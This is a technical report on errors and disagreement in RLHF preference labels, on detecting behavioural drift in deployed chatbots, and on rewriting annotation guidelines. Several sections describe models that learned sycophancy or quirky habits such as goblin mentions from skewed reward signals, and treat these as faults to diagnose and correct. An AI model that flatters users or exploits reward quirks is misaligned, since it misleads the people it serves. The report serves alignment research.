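Reward models can check a whole dataset with little effort. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight highly ranked reward models to score both answers in every HH-RLHF pair, then counted how many models agreed with the human label. None of the models agreed with the label in 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed in another 18.7%, together about a quarter of the dataset. All eight agreed with the label in only 37% of pairs.

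Pan and colleagues reported 39% for the same dataset, but they measured something different. They used Cleanlab, which compares each label with a classifier's predictions instead of taking a vote among reward models. Their total is also 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that Cleanlab judged each answer separately. Judged that way, a poor answer that was rightly preferred to a worse one would look mislabelled.

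To find out what the disputed labels had in common, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each of four groups, ranging from pairs whose labels none of the eight models supported to pairs whose labels all eight supported. Three people relabelled each pair and explained their choices. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, which the original annotators could not.

Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the label favoured a suggestion to ask the dog and rejected an answer recommending a large bed and some toys. Yeh and colleagues examined pairs where no reward model had scored the chosen reply higher and a majority of the new annotators reversed the label. They attributed 64% of these reversals to clear mistakes, though that percentage comes from at most 40 pairs. Even if the new annotators had reversed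 every label in this group, clear mistakes of this kind would make up only about 4.6% of HH-RLHF. The larger groups must contain other mistakes, and Wu put the total at 10–15%, but both figures are well below 39%.

Many of the other doubtful pairs had no right label. In the harmlessness data, both answers were often bad. For example, both might explain how to cheat in an exam, and the annotator still had to choose one. When the new annotators called both answers bad, the reason was harmful advice in 39% of cases and false or irrelevant content in 36%.

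Eight reward models also provide less evidence than eight independent votes would, because such models often learn from the same preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges consistently named a winner even when people were divided, and that they penalised answers that asked the user to clarify a vague request. If a developer used such a judge to check labels, it would flag some that reasonable people had chosen.

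### Noise or honest disagreement

Researchers disagree about what to do with contested labels. Pan and colleagues treat them mainly as noise from tired, inattentive or inexpert annotators, and their training method leaves out the same share of the data as Cleanlab flags, which would be 39% for HH-RLHF. They tested the method by flipping labels, and it worked best when it left out about as many items as they had flipped. This is good evidence that filtering can handle artificial errors, but it doesn't show that the labels removed from HH-RLHF would be errors, because nobody knows the correct answers there.

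Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement has stable causes. They identified ten causes by reading 100 contested pairs from each of two datasets, and three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each. The table gives the share of contested pairs in which they found each cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
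|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited. Either could be what the user wanted. Annotators also sometimes disagreed strongly. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator found the first answer significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better.

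The last row of the table gives some support to the view that disagreement can come from labelling mistakes. When one annotator notices an error in an answer and another misses it, one of their labels is probably wrong. Such cases could account for up to a quarter of the contested pairs in HelpSteer2. The classification is also uncertain, because the researchers had moderate agreement about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

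Yeh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by asking annotators for their reasons. Of the pairs their three annotators disagreed on, they attributed 37% to different thresholds, where annotators saw the same flaw but differed on how much it mattered. They attributed another 29% to different criteria, such as whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question, 28% to taste, and only 2% to clear mistakes. Three people who have to explain every choice are probably more careful than ordinary annotators, so the share of mistakes in a commercial dataset is likely to be higher. Written reasons are also weaker evidence than they look, because Wu's participants readily justified choices they had not made.

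Neither side's evidence supports treating all contested labels the same way. Filtering them out makes sense when they are slips, but when people apply different criteria or thresholds, it hides a question the guideline could have answered.

### When people disagree with themselves

Asking the same person again helps to separate noise from taste, because someone with a settled minority taste will repeat the choice and someone who guessed often will not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, build on this idea, which comes from survey research. They distinguish four kinds of response:

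- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.
- A constructed preference is an opinion formed on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind.
- A measurement artefact comes from a misunderstood or badly presented task.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values.

Their diagnostics repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the answers, or compare a person's views across related items. Only a genuine preference should stay consistent across all of these tests.

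Some of the conflicting scores in PRISM came from one person rating the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 such cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

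These shares apply only to responses already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show that most preference labels are non-attitudes. The classification also relied heavily on the content of the prompt. For example, an erratic score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to prefer.

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the paired ratings for them differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. This example shows that wording alone can move a rating across the whole scale, but three pairs are too few to establish how common this is.

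The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who treats inconsistency as random noise could therefore end up with a more permissive model.

The 18.6% does not measure how many of the original verdicts were wrong, because removing any group of annotators will change the result of some close votes. The rating scale may also explain part of the difference between the two halves, since someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent without judging anything carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits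 explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a team can't avoid the problem by screening for these traits when hiring annotators.

### Errors that everyone shares

All these checks rely on mismatches to reveal errors, and an error that annotators share may not produce one. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 60% of annotators prefer the answer with a compliment when two answers are otherwise equal. They can pass test questions with obvious answers, and they may make the same choices when asked again. Experts with the same taste will agree with them. Reliability estimates will give more weight to the annotators closest to the consensus and less to those who resist the compliment.

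Majority voting makes this error worse, although it protects against independent slips. If five annotators judge each pair and the majority sets the label, the answer with the compliment wins 68% of the time instead of 60%. The reward for a compliment nearly doubles, from 0.41 to 0.77. With a KL weight β of 0.1 and a starting rate of 1%, full optimisation would put compliments in about 96% of answers, compared with 37% if the reward model had learned from individual labels.

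A shared misreading of the guideline is just as hard to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeated items won't reveal the difference. Statistical tests can find groups of annotators who use a criterion differently. But if the whole team misreads the criterion in the same way, there are no groups to compare, and the developer has to ask annotators what they think it means.

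Annotators may also all miss the same factual error because they lack the time or knowledge to check it. Training can increase the share of errors they miss. Suppose half of a model's errors are easy to see and half are hard, and annotators catch 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. If training then removes nine-tenths of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, annotators working just as carefully will catch only 26% of the remaining errors. They would still score as well as before on test questions written for the earlier model, so a team needs to replace those questions as the model changes.

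AI can help decide which labels people should recheck, but it may direct them away from errors that the annotators and the models share. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck labels that every reward model disagrees with, and assigning more people to pairs on which the models disagree with each other and fewer to pairs on which they agree. They did not test this approach. It would probably catch many slips at low cost, but it would assign the fewest people to the 37% of HH-RLHF labels that all eight models agree with, which would include the shared errors. To find those errors, a developer has to spend some of the checking budget on a random sample of labels that the models agree with, and give the checkers the time and information that the original annotators lacked.

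## Noticing drift in a deployed model and tracing it to its source

An error that every annotator shares can pass all the checks on the labels and show up only in the trained model's answers. The developer then has to notice that the model has changed, rule out causes outside training, and find the reward signal, dataset or labels responsible before correcting the error.

### Ways of noticing drift

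Developers test a new model before release by running it on fixed sets of prompts and scoring the answers. These tests can measure a known trait precisely and compare versions, but they cover only what someone thought to test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update (*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*).

People who talk to the model can notice things that nobody had planned to measure. OpenAI has internal experts spend time with each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". But a tester who reads 300 answers has only a 26% chance of seeing a habit that appears in one answer in a thousand. Impressions are also hard to act on when the numbers look good. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the April update that did not show up in the other measurements.

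In an A/B test, the developer gives the new model to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares them with everyone else. Interconnects lists engagement time and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings among OpenAI's measures. Because the group is chosen at random, a clear difference probably comes from the new model, but a trait that users enjoy, such as flattery, will look like an improvement. Average ratings also hide rare faults. Suppose users approve of 90% of the answers they rate, and an irritating habit lowers this to 80% in the 1% of answers that contain it. Overall approval falls only to 89.9%, and the developer would need about 1.4 million ratings from each group to detect the fall reliably.

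Users and staff can also report problems in their own words. OpenAI first counted its model's mentions of goblins because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few such mentions asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Reports rarely show how common a fault is, and early ones are easy to dismiss. Anthropic could hardly distinguish the first complaints about Claude in August 2025 from normal variation in feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Some users take their own measurements. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes a complaint about the coding tool Claude Code that cited 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Even with this much evidence, outsiders can analyse only the sessions they can collect.

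The developer can count how often a trait appears in all its production traffic and break the count down by product, language or setting. OpenAI found that one personality option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. A concentration like that suggests where to look for the cause. The next step is to read the conversations, but privacy rules can limit this. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that its own privacy controls had kept engineers from examining many of the interactions they needed.

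### How many answers a count needs

The number of answers needed to detect a change depends on how common the trait is before and after. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of answers in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an unchanged rate triggers a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

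OpenAI reported that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but did not publish the starting rate. If the word had appeared in 0.1% of answers before the launch, it would have appeared in 0.275% afterwards. To detect that rise, the formula gives a sample of about 9,600 answers per period. About 10 answers in the first sample and 26 in the second would be expected to contain the word. A large service produces that many answers almost at once. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to just 0.11% would take about 1.6 million answers per period.

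Knowing which trait to count is harder. A developer could track 1,000 words or habits, but each comparison would produce about 50 false alarms at the 5% significance level. Dividing that level by 1,000 prevents most of them and raises the required sample only to about 29,000. The developer would still catch "goblin" only if a person, or a program that lists unusual words, had added it to the tracked words.

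Drift is harder to detect in traits that a text search can't find. Suppose an LLM judge catches every case of flattery but also wrongly flags 1% of the other answers. Detecting the same rise from 0.1% to 0.275% then takes about 61,000 answers per period, because false positives outnumber the real cases. If the judge's error rate also differs between the two models' writing styles, the count can show a drift that did not happen.

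The formula treats answers as independent, but answers from the same conversation are not. A shift in what people ask can also change the count, for example if many users start writing fantasy stories. The developer can avoid this by giving the old and new models the same prompts.

### Ruling out causes outside training

A deployed model can give worse answers without having learned anything wrong, and in those cases relabelling will not help. Three infrastructure bugs caused the problems behind the August 2025 complaints about Claude. Anthropic's evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three product changes. These changes reached different parts of the traffic on different schedules, so users described very different symptoms,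 according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

A developer can separate such cases by sending the same prompts to the same model through the product and through the bare programming interface. If the trait appears only in the product, the likely causes are the product's settings and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). If it appears both ways, and the previous model doesn't have it, training is the most likely cause. The developer can then measure the trait in copies of the model saved during training to see whether it arose in supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

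The trait may also appear on prompts where nothing rewarded it. OpenAI's goblin reward applied only when the prompt asked for the nerdy personality, yet goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. A developer therefore can't rule out a reward signal as the cause just because it didn't apply to the kind of conversation where users noticed the problem.

### Comparing rewards on the same prompt

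When the developer knows the trait and suspects that a reward signal caused it, the most direct test is to compare the rewards for answers with and without the trait. Reinforcement learning already produces answers to compare, because the model usually writes several for each training prompt.

1. Choose prompts for which some of the answers contain the trait and others don't.
2. Score all the answers with each reward signal separately.
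3. For each prompt and signal, subtract the average score without the trait from the average score with it.
4. Average the differences over many prompts, and check whether they mostly have the same sign across datasets.

OpenAI used this comparison to identify the signal that favoured goblins, with help from its coding agent Codex. Keeping the prompt fixed matters because easy prompts may produce both high scores and a particular style.

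The calculation must also include the signals' weights. Suppose an answer with a compliment scores 0.05 lower on correctness and 0.4 higher on user feedback, and other signals are neutral. With weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.05 for user feedback, the compliment lowers the answer's total score by 0.01. If the developer raises the weight of user feedback to 0.2, the compliment raises the total by 0.05. Training now rewards flattery, but comparing the signals separately would miss this because neither has changed. Willison quotes OpenAI's early assessment that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have combined to tip the April 2025 model towards sycophancy.

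Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward may be for the playfulness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* isolates a trait by having a language model rewrite an answer to add the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any general polish it adds should largely cancel out when the two are compared.

The study applied this to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. Four reward models trained on the same public data scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs, but on only about 15% of the list formatting pairs.

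The study also checked 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The models therefore seem to have learned their preference for lists from the annotators, and a developer who wants fewer lists would have to say so in the guideline. The preference for jargon looks more like a fault in the reward model, because the annotators favoured jargon only slightly and the new judges did not share the preference.

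*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* concludes that reward models can turn subtle imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences. Its measurements don't quite establish this, because they record which answer wins but not by how much. A reward model that had learned the data's 54.4% lean toward jargon exactly would add about 0.18 to the reward of every answer with jargon, so it would prefer the jargon answer in every otherwise equal pair. A developer can check whether the model has exaggerated the lean by comparing the average difference in reward between otherwise equal answers with and without jargon to 0.18.

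### Auditing what a preference dataset rewards

If the developer doesn't know which trait to suspect, or wants to know whether a particular dataset is responsible, the audit can start from the data. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, divide the features of an answer into targets, which the developer wants the reward model to learn, and spoilers, which it may learn by accident. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark the texts in HH-RLHF for two targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 spoilers, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a reward model's scores to the formula

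r = α + β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + … + ε

where α is a separate constant for each prompt, each t is 1 if the text has that feature and 0 if not, and ε is what the features leave unexplained. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the others stay the same.

Fitting the formula to reward models from before and after training on a dataset helps show whether a bias predates that training. Revel and colleagues compared a public reward model trained on three other datasets with a version that had also trained on HH-RLHF. The value of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as intended, while the value of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A developer who wanted to remove the remaining bonus for eloquence would be wrong to start with the HH-RLHF labels, because the bonus was larger before the model was trained on them.

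The later model still gave the rejected answer the higher score in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both models did, but on only 34% of the pairs where both ranked against it. Some of those labels are probably wrong, but the models may also share a bias. Revel and colleagues warn that different language models can mark the same features differently. Their method also needs a list of features in advance, so it would miss one that nobody thought to list, such as goblins.

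*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that doesn't require anyone to choose the features in advance. A program converts each answer in a pair into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one vector from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few active features, then learns 32 ways in which answers in the dataset differ, using about four for each pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. A second model checks the description against 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

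Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. In votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels where this feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. This improvement is good evidence that the audit had identified the labels responsible.

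Another result shows why people still have to read the pairs. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggested that sustainability had little to do with the prompts. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it matters, and the remedy would be to collect pairs in which it is relevant.

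For each dataset, the method tests five descriptions of each of the 32 features on 300 pairs per description, which takes 48,000 calls to a small judge model. Most developers can afford this, but the features describe the data incompletely. They predicted preferences with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. AUC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The features therefore missed about a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, because the vectors are unlikely to capture correctness, so the audit would probably miss a bias towards confident mistakes.

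The audit can also miss rare habits, since a network with 32 features is unlikely to use one for a word found in 0.1% of answers. It can detect only traits that differ between the two answers in a pair. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), which reused the technique, had much more trouble finding distinctive features in Community Alignment than in PRISM, probably because all the Community Alignment answers came from one model.

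Other methods ask a language model to explain the choices directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns preference data into written principles, but Movva and colleagues' method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas have a model suggest reasons for choosing either option and condense them into a few named dimensions. These dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers. A developer can use such lists for ideas about which traits to count, but a trait's absence from a list is weak evidence that the data doesn't reward it.

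### Estimating each label's contribution

Once the developer has tied a trait to a dataset, influence functions can rank the labels by how much they contributed to it. An influence function estimates how a trained model's performance on some chosen examples would change if one training label counted slightly more. This avoids retraining the model once for every label. The formula is

influence = −g_val · H⁻¹ g_label

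Here g_label is the gradient of the model's error on that label, and g_val is the gradient of its error on the chosen examples. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error, which reflects how strongly the other labels constrain the model's parameters. A positive influence means the label makes the model worse on the chosen examples.

To find labels that taught a reward model to favour length, the developer collects pairs in which a short, helpful answer rightly beat a long one, computes each training label's influence on those pairs, and has people inspect the labels with the highest values. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, using 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. In one test they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. They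 trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on each altered dataset.

Influence scores identified the reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods. Influence scores also outperformed GPT-4o, more so on sycophancy than on length, though newer LLM judges might do better. About 50 well-chosen examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took the examples from HelpSteer2 instead, the AUC fell to 0.62.

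The method also worked on real labels. Min and colleagues had people inspect the 100 original HH-RLHF labels that it flagged as contributing most to a preference for length. The inspectors judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 to be ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong.

The 38 correct labels show that influence measures which way a label moves the reward model, not whether the label is correct. In the earlier example, 55% of annotators prefer a compliment. Suppose that preference is all a reward model has to learn. Measured on one pair in which the plainer answer should win, every label for a compliment has an influence of +1 and every label against one has −1.22, whatever the annotators' reasons. Reversing all the labels with high influence would teach the reward model to penalise long answers that should have won.

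Min and colleagues took 11.1 hours to prepare the gradients and then 92 seconds to compute the influences. They compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which reduces the storage for 100,000 pairs from 16 terabytes to about 26 gigabytes. After the first trait, testing another takes little more than collecting new examples. The calculation relies on approximations that may get worse in larger models, and it traces the labels' influence only on the reward model, not on the policy that users interact with.

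To check whether the guideline caused the flagged labels, the developer can group them by annotator, date and guideline version. If a few annotators produced most of them, those people may have misread the instructions. If they come from all the annotators and begin with a new version of the guideline, its wording is the more likely cause. Min and colleagues also simulated an annotator who gave the wrong priority to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They adjusted those priorities using influence scores based on an expert's 432 pairs, which raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. However, the simulation assumed that the annotator and the expert would rate each quality of an answer identically, and real annotators are less consistent than the simulated one.

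### Matching symptoms to the faulty part

The table gives the most likely source of drift for each pattern of evidence and a way to confirm it. Drift can have two sources at once, for instance when a reward signal starts a habit and the developer then trains the next model on answers that contain it.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators and experts who follow the guideline all favour the trait | Guideline | Have annotators relabel a sample under new wording |
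| The lean comes from a few annotators or batches, or contradicts the guideline | Labels | Recheck the labels with the most influence |
| The labels are balanced, but the reward model favours the trait | Reward model | Score rewritten pairs that differ only in the trait |
| Each signal treats the trait as before, but the total reward now favours it | Weighting of signals | Recalculate the total with the old weights |
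| The trait persists after the developer has removed the reward for it | Reuse of model outputs as training data | Search the fine-tuning examples for the trait and find out which model wrote them |

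## Turning errors into clearer guidelines

If a labelling error comes from the guideline, the developer has to rewrite the guideline, because relabelling the data under the old wording would mostly reproduce the old labels. Readers who took no part in the discussion behind the new wording also have to be able to apply it correctly. The developer can test this only by having annotators or an LLM judge apply it to examples.

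### From four bullet points to a training programme

The copied summaries described earlier came from very short instructions. For Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues gave labellers four bullet points, none of which mentioned copying. They told labellers that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and that a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. The researchers added about 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves.

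A rule against copying would have made the summaries less accurate. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model. The model that copied produced 29 accurate summaries, while a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries produced 19. For Reddit posts, the counts were 26 and 8. The models that used their own words often introduced errors by swapping names or combining sentences. A better guideline would have had to specify how much accuracy labellers should give up for a summary in fresh words.

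The team also found labelling problems too late. Labels went straight into a reward model during training, so a careless worker's choices might already have influenced the model by the time anyone noticed.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected labels in large batches instead, and put much more work into selecting, training and supporting labellers. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labellers and discussed their disagreements before drafting instructions for a larger group. New labellers did paid practice, in which they sometimes saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. These labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours.

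The new instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. Separate instructions for rating summaries from 1 to 7 were detailed but incomplete. A summary containing anything not in the post could score at most 5 for accuracy, and one without errors scored 7, but the instructions didn't explain when to give a 6. They referred confused labellers to a list of frequently asked questions.

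Labellers agreed with researchers more closely in Stiennon and colleagues' project than in Ziegler and colleagues'. Stiennon's labellers chose the same summary out of two as the researchers 77% of the time on the best-measured part of the data, and an estimated 73% across all the training labels. Ziegler's labellers chose the best of four Reddit summaries, and their agreement with researchers is reported as 38% in one place and 46% in another. After a kappa-style correction for chance (50% for two options, 25% for four), agreement rose from 0.17–0.28 to 0.46–0.54. Researchers agreed with one another about as well in both projects (0.48 and 0.46), so the task had probably not become easier. The comparison is rough because Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs on which someone had no preference.

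It is less clear whether the instructions reduced the copying. Stiennon and colleagues checked that their models did more than copy, but they had started reinforcement learning from a model that already imitated human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had tried the same starting point with the old instructions, and it had cut whole-sentence copying from Reddit posts from 71% to 6%.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept up its close contact with labellers and revised the instructions during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent. It initially asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they had to guess how somebody might use the text. The team replaced the question with ones about what was visible in the text, such as violent content or insults to a protected group.

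The team also wrote a rule for conflicts between criteria. Labellers were to rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher, unless the other was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. This rule applied only to the final evaluation, so it could help measure the model's behaviour but not improve it.

Labellers can find a guideline clear and still read it differently, so a developer has to compare their labels as well as ask whether it is clear. All 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but InstructGPT's labellers chose the same answer only 72.6% of the time.

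### Criteria that change during grading

People need criteria to judge answers, but they work out some of those criteria while judging, so even a careful team can't finish a guideline before it has seen the answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). The term refers to changes in people's standards, whereas elsewhere in this report drift means an unintended change in a model's behaviour.

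The researchers watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool for writing criteria and grading output. In the task they provided, a model had to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to accept answers in which most were.

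People could also agree on a short criterion but interpret it differently. Participants had a rule against hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the hash sign. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Several participants wanted to go back and change earlier grades. Another gave some outputs a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous grades, even though they didn't think the outputs were bad. If this person had been an annotator, a check based on repeated items would have counted that consistency as a sign of quality.

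The study was small and qualitative. Its participants developed their own criteria in a single session, and the researchers did not measure what share of the labels would have changed. Professional annotators who follow someone else's guideline may change their standards less, or may change them without telling anyone.

Changing a criterion in response to the output can be sensible, but it can also mean that labellers have got used to a model's faults. Ziegler and colleagues noticed a similar effect when they tried scores from 1 to 10, which shifted during training as labellers adjusted to the changing model's output. If a model flatters users slightly in every answer, labellers may gradually stop treating flattery as a fault.

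Stiennon and colleagues checked for such shifts by including in most batches some comparisons between a summary from an early model and one written by a person. If labellers began to choose the model's summary more often, their standards had probably changed, because the sources of the summaries had not. The rate at which they chose it stayed roughly constant. This check needs a fair number of comparisons, because with 400 in each batch, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 7 percentage points between two batches.

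Criteria drift also makes old labels outdated. If the guideline changes halfway through a project, the earlier labels follow different rules from the later ones, and the reward model learns a mixture of the two. The developer can relabel the early data or leave some of it out, but first needs to know which version of the guideline each annotator used.

### The revision cycle

The practical response to criteria drift is to alternate between writing and grading. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure for doing this with content policies, the rules about what users may post on a platform:

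1. Experts choose a small number of examples and label them according to the policy.
2. A language model reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' labels.
3. The experts look at the mismatches, ask the model for its reasons and identify unclear wording.
4. They amend the policy, and the model labels the examples again. The cycle continues until the experts are satisfied.

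Experts can adapt the procedure to preference pairs. Suppose the guideline for the café example is only to prefer the answer that best serves the user's purpose. Experts label 50 pairs of answers about users' plans, and the model's labels differ from theirs on ten. In six of these, the model's label favours an encouraging answer over one that points out a serious flaw. The generated explanation is that people who share a plan want support, and the guideline's wording allows that interpretation. The experts add an instruction to prefer the answer that names a flaw if the flaw could change the user's decision, even when the other answer is kinder. The model then labels the pairs again.

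Only some mismatches call for new wording. The expert may have slipped, in which case the gold label needs correcting, or the model may be unable to follow a rule that people find easy. A second expert who has read the guideline but not discussed it can help separate these cases. If the second expert chooses the same label as the model, the problem is probably in the first expert's label or the guideline. If both experts agree and only one weak model differs, rewriting the guideline may make it longer without making it clearer.

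Labelling with a model is a useful test of a guideline because the model has no access to the discussions in which the experts settled difficult points. But it may fill gaps in the text with what it learned in training. If what it learned happens to match the experts' assumptions, the labels will agree even though the guideline is incomplete, and the gap may appear only when human annotators or another model use the guideline. The team can test an important passage by deleting it and repeating the labelling. If the labels don't change, the earlier agreement was not evidence that the passage was clear.

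The cycle can also fit the text too closely to its examples, since the steps OpenAI lists use the same set each time. Suppose the model matches 45 of the 50 labels after several rounds. If these examples were new, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. But the experts looked at these examples while amending the text, so the rate on new ones is probably lower than 90%. A second set that nobody consults while rewriting gives a fairer estimate.

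OpenAI claimed that its method shortened the cycle of policy changes from months to hours, but published no timings to support this. The claim is also about moderation, where GPT-4 could apply a new policy as soon as it was given one. In RLHF, a new guideline doesn't affect users until annotators have applied it to data and the developer has trained and released another model. At best, the method would save time on writing the guideline and on any labelling that an LLM judge can do.

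### A clarified codebook

Two studies from 2026 measured the effect of revising written instructions. Both concern classifying texts in social research, where researchers call an annotation guideline a codebook.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 studies in political science. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 language models each judged 100 texts per study. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases with one another, so people and models had the same written guidance. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

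α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Among the three people, alpha ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is slightly worse than chance. The models mostly had trouble with the same tasks. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 among people and 0.47 to 0.64 between people and each model, excluding the oldest, Mistral-7B. On the other seven, it averaged 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models.

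The models also disagreed about the same individual texts as the people did. On the higher-agreement tasks, the average model matched the third researcher on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed, and on 66% when they disagreed. This suggests that many of the disagreements came from the texts or the rules, since people and models are unlikely to slip on the same texts by chance.

To test whether clearer rules would help, the researchers rewrote the codebook for one of the harder tasks, identifying references to an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Before the change, two coders gave the same answer on 64% of the texts. If the overall mix of answers stayed the same, the new alpha corresponds to about 82% agreement.

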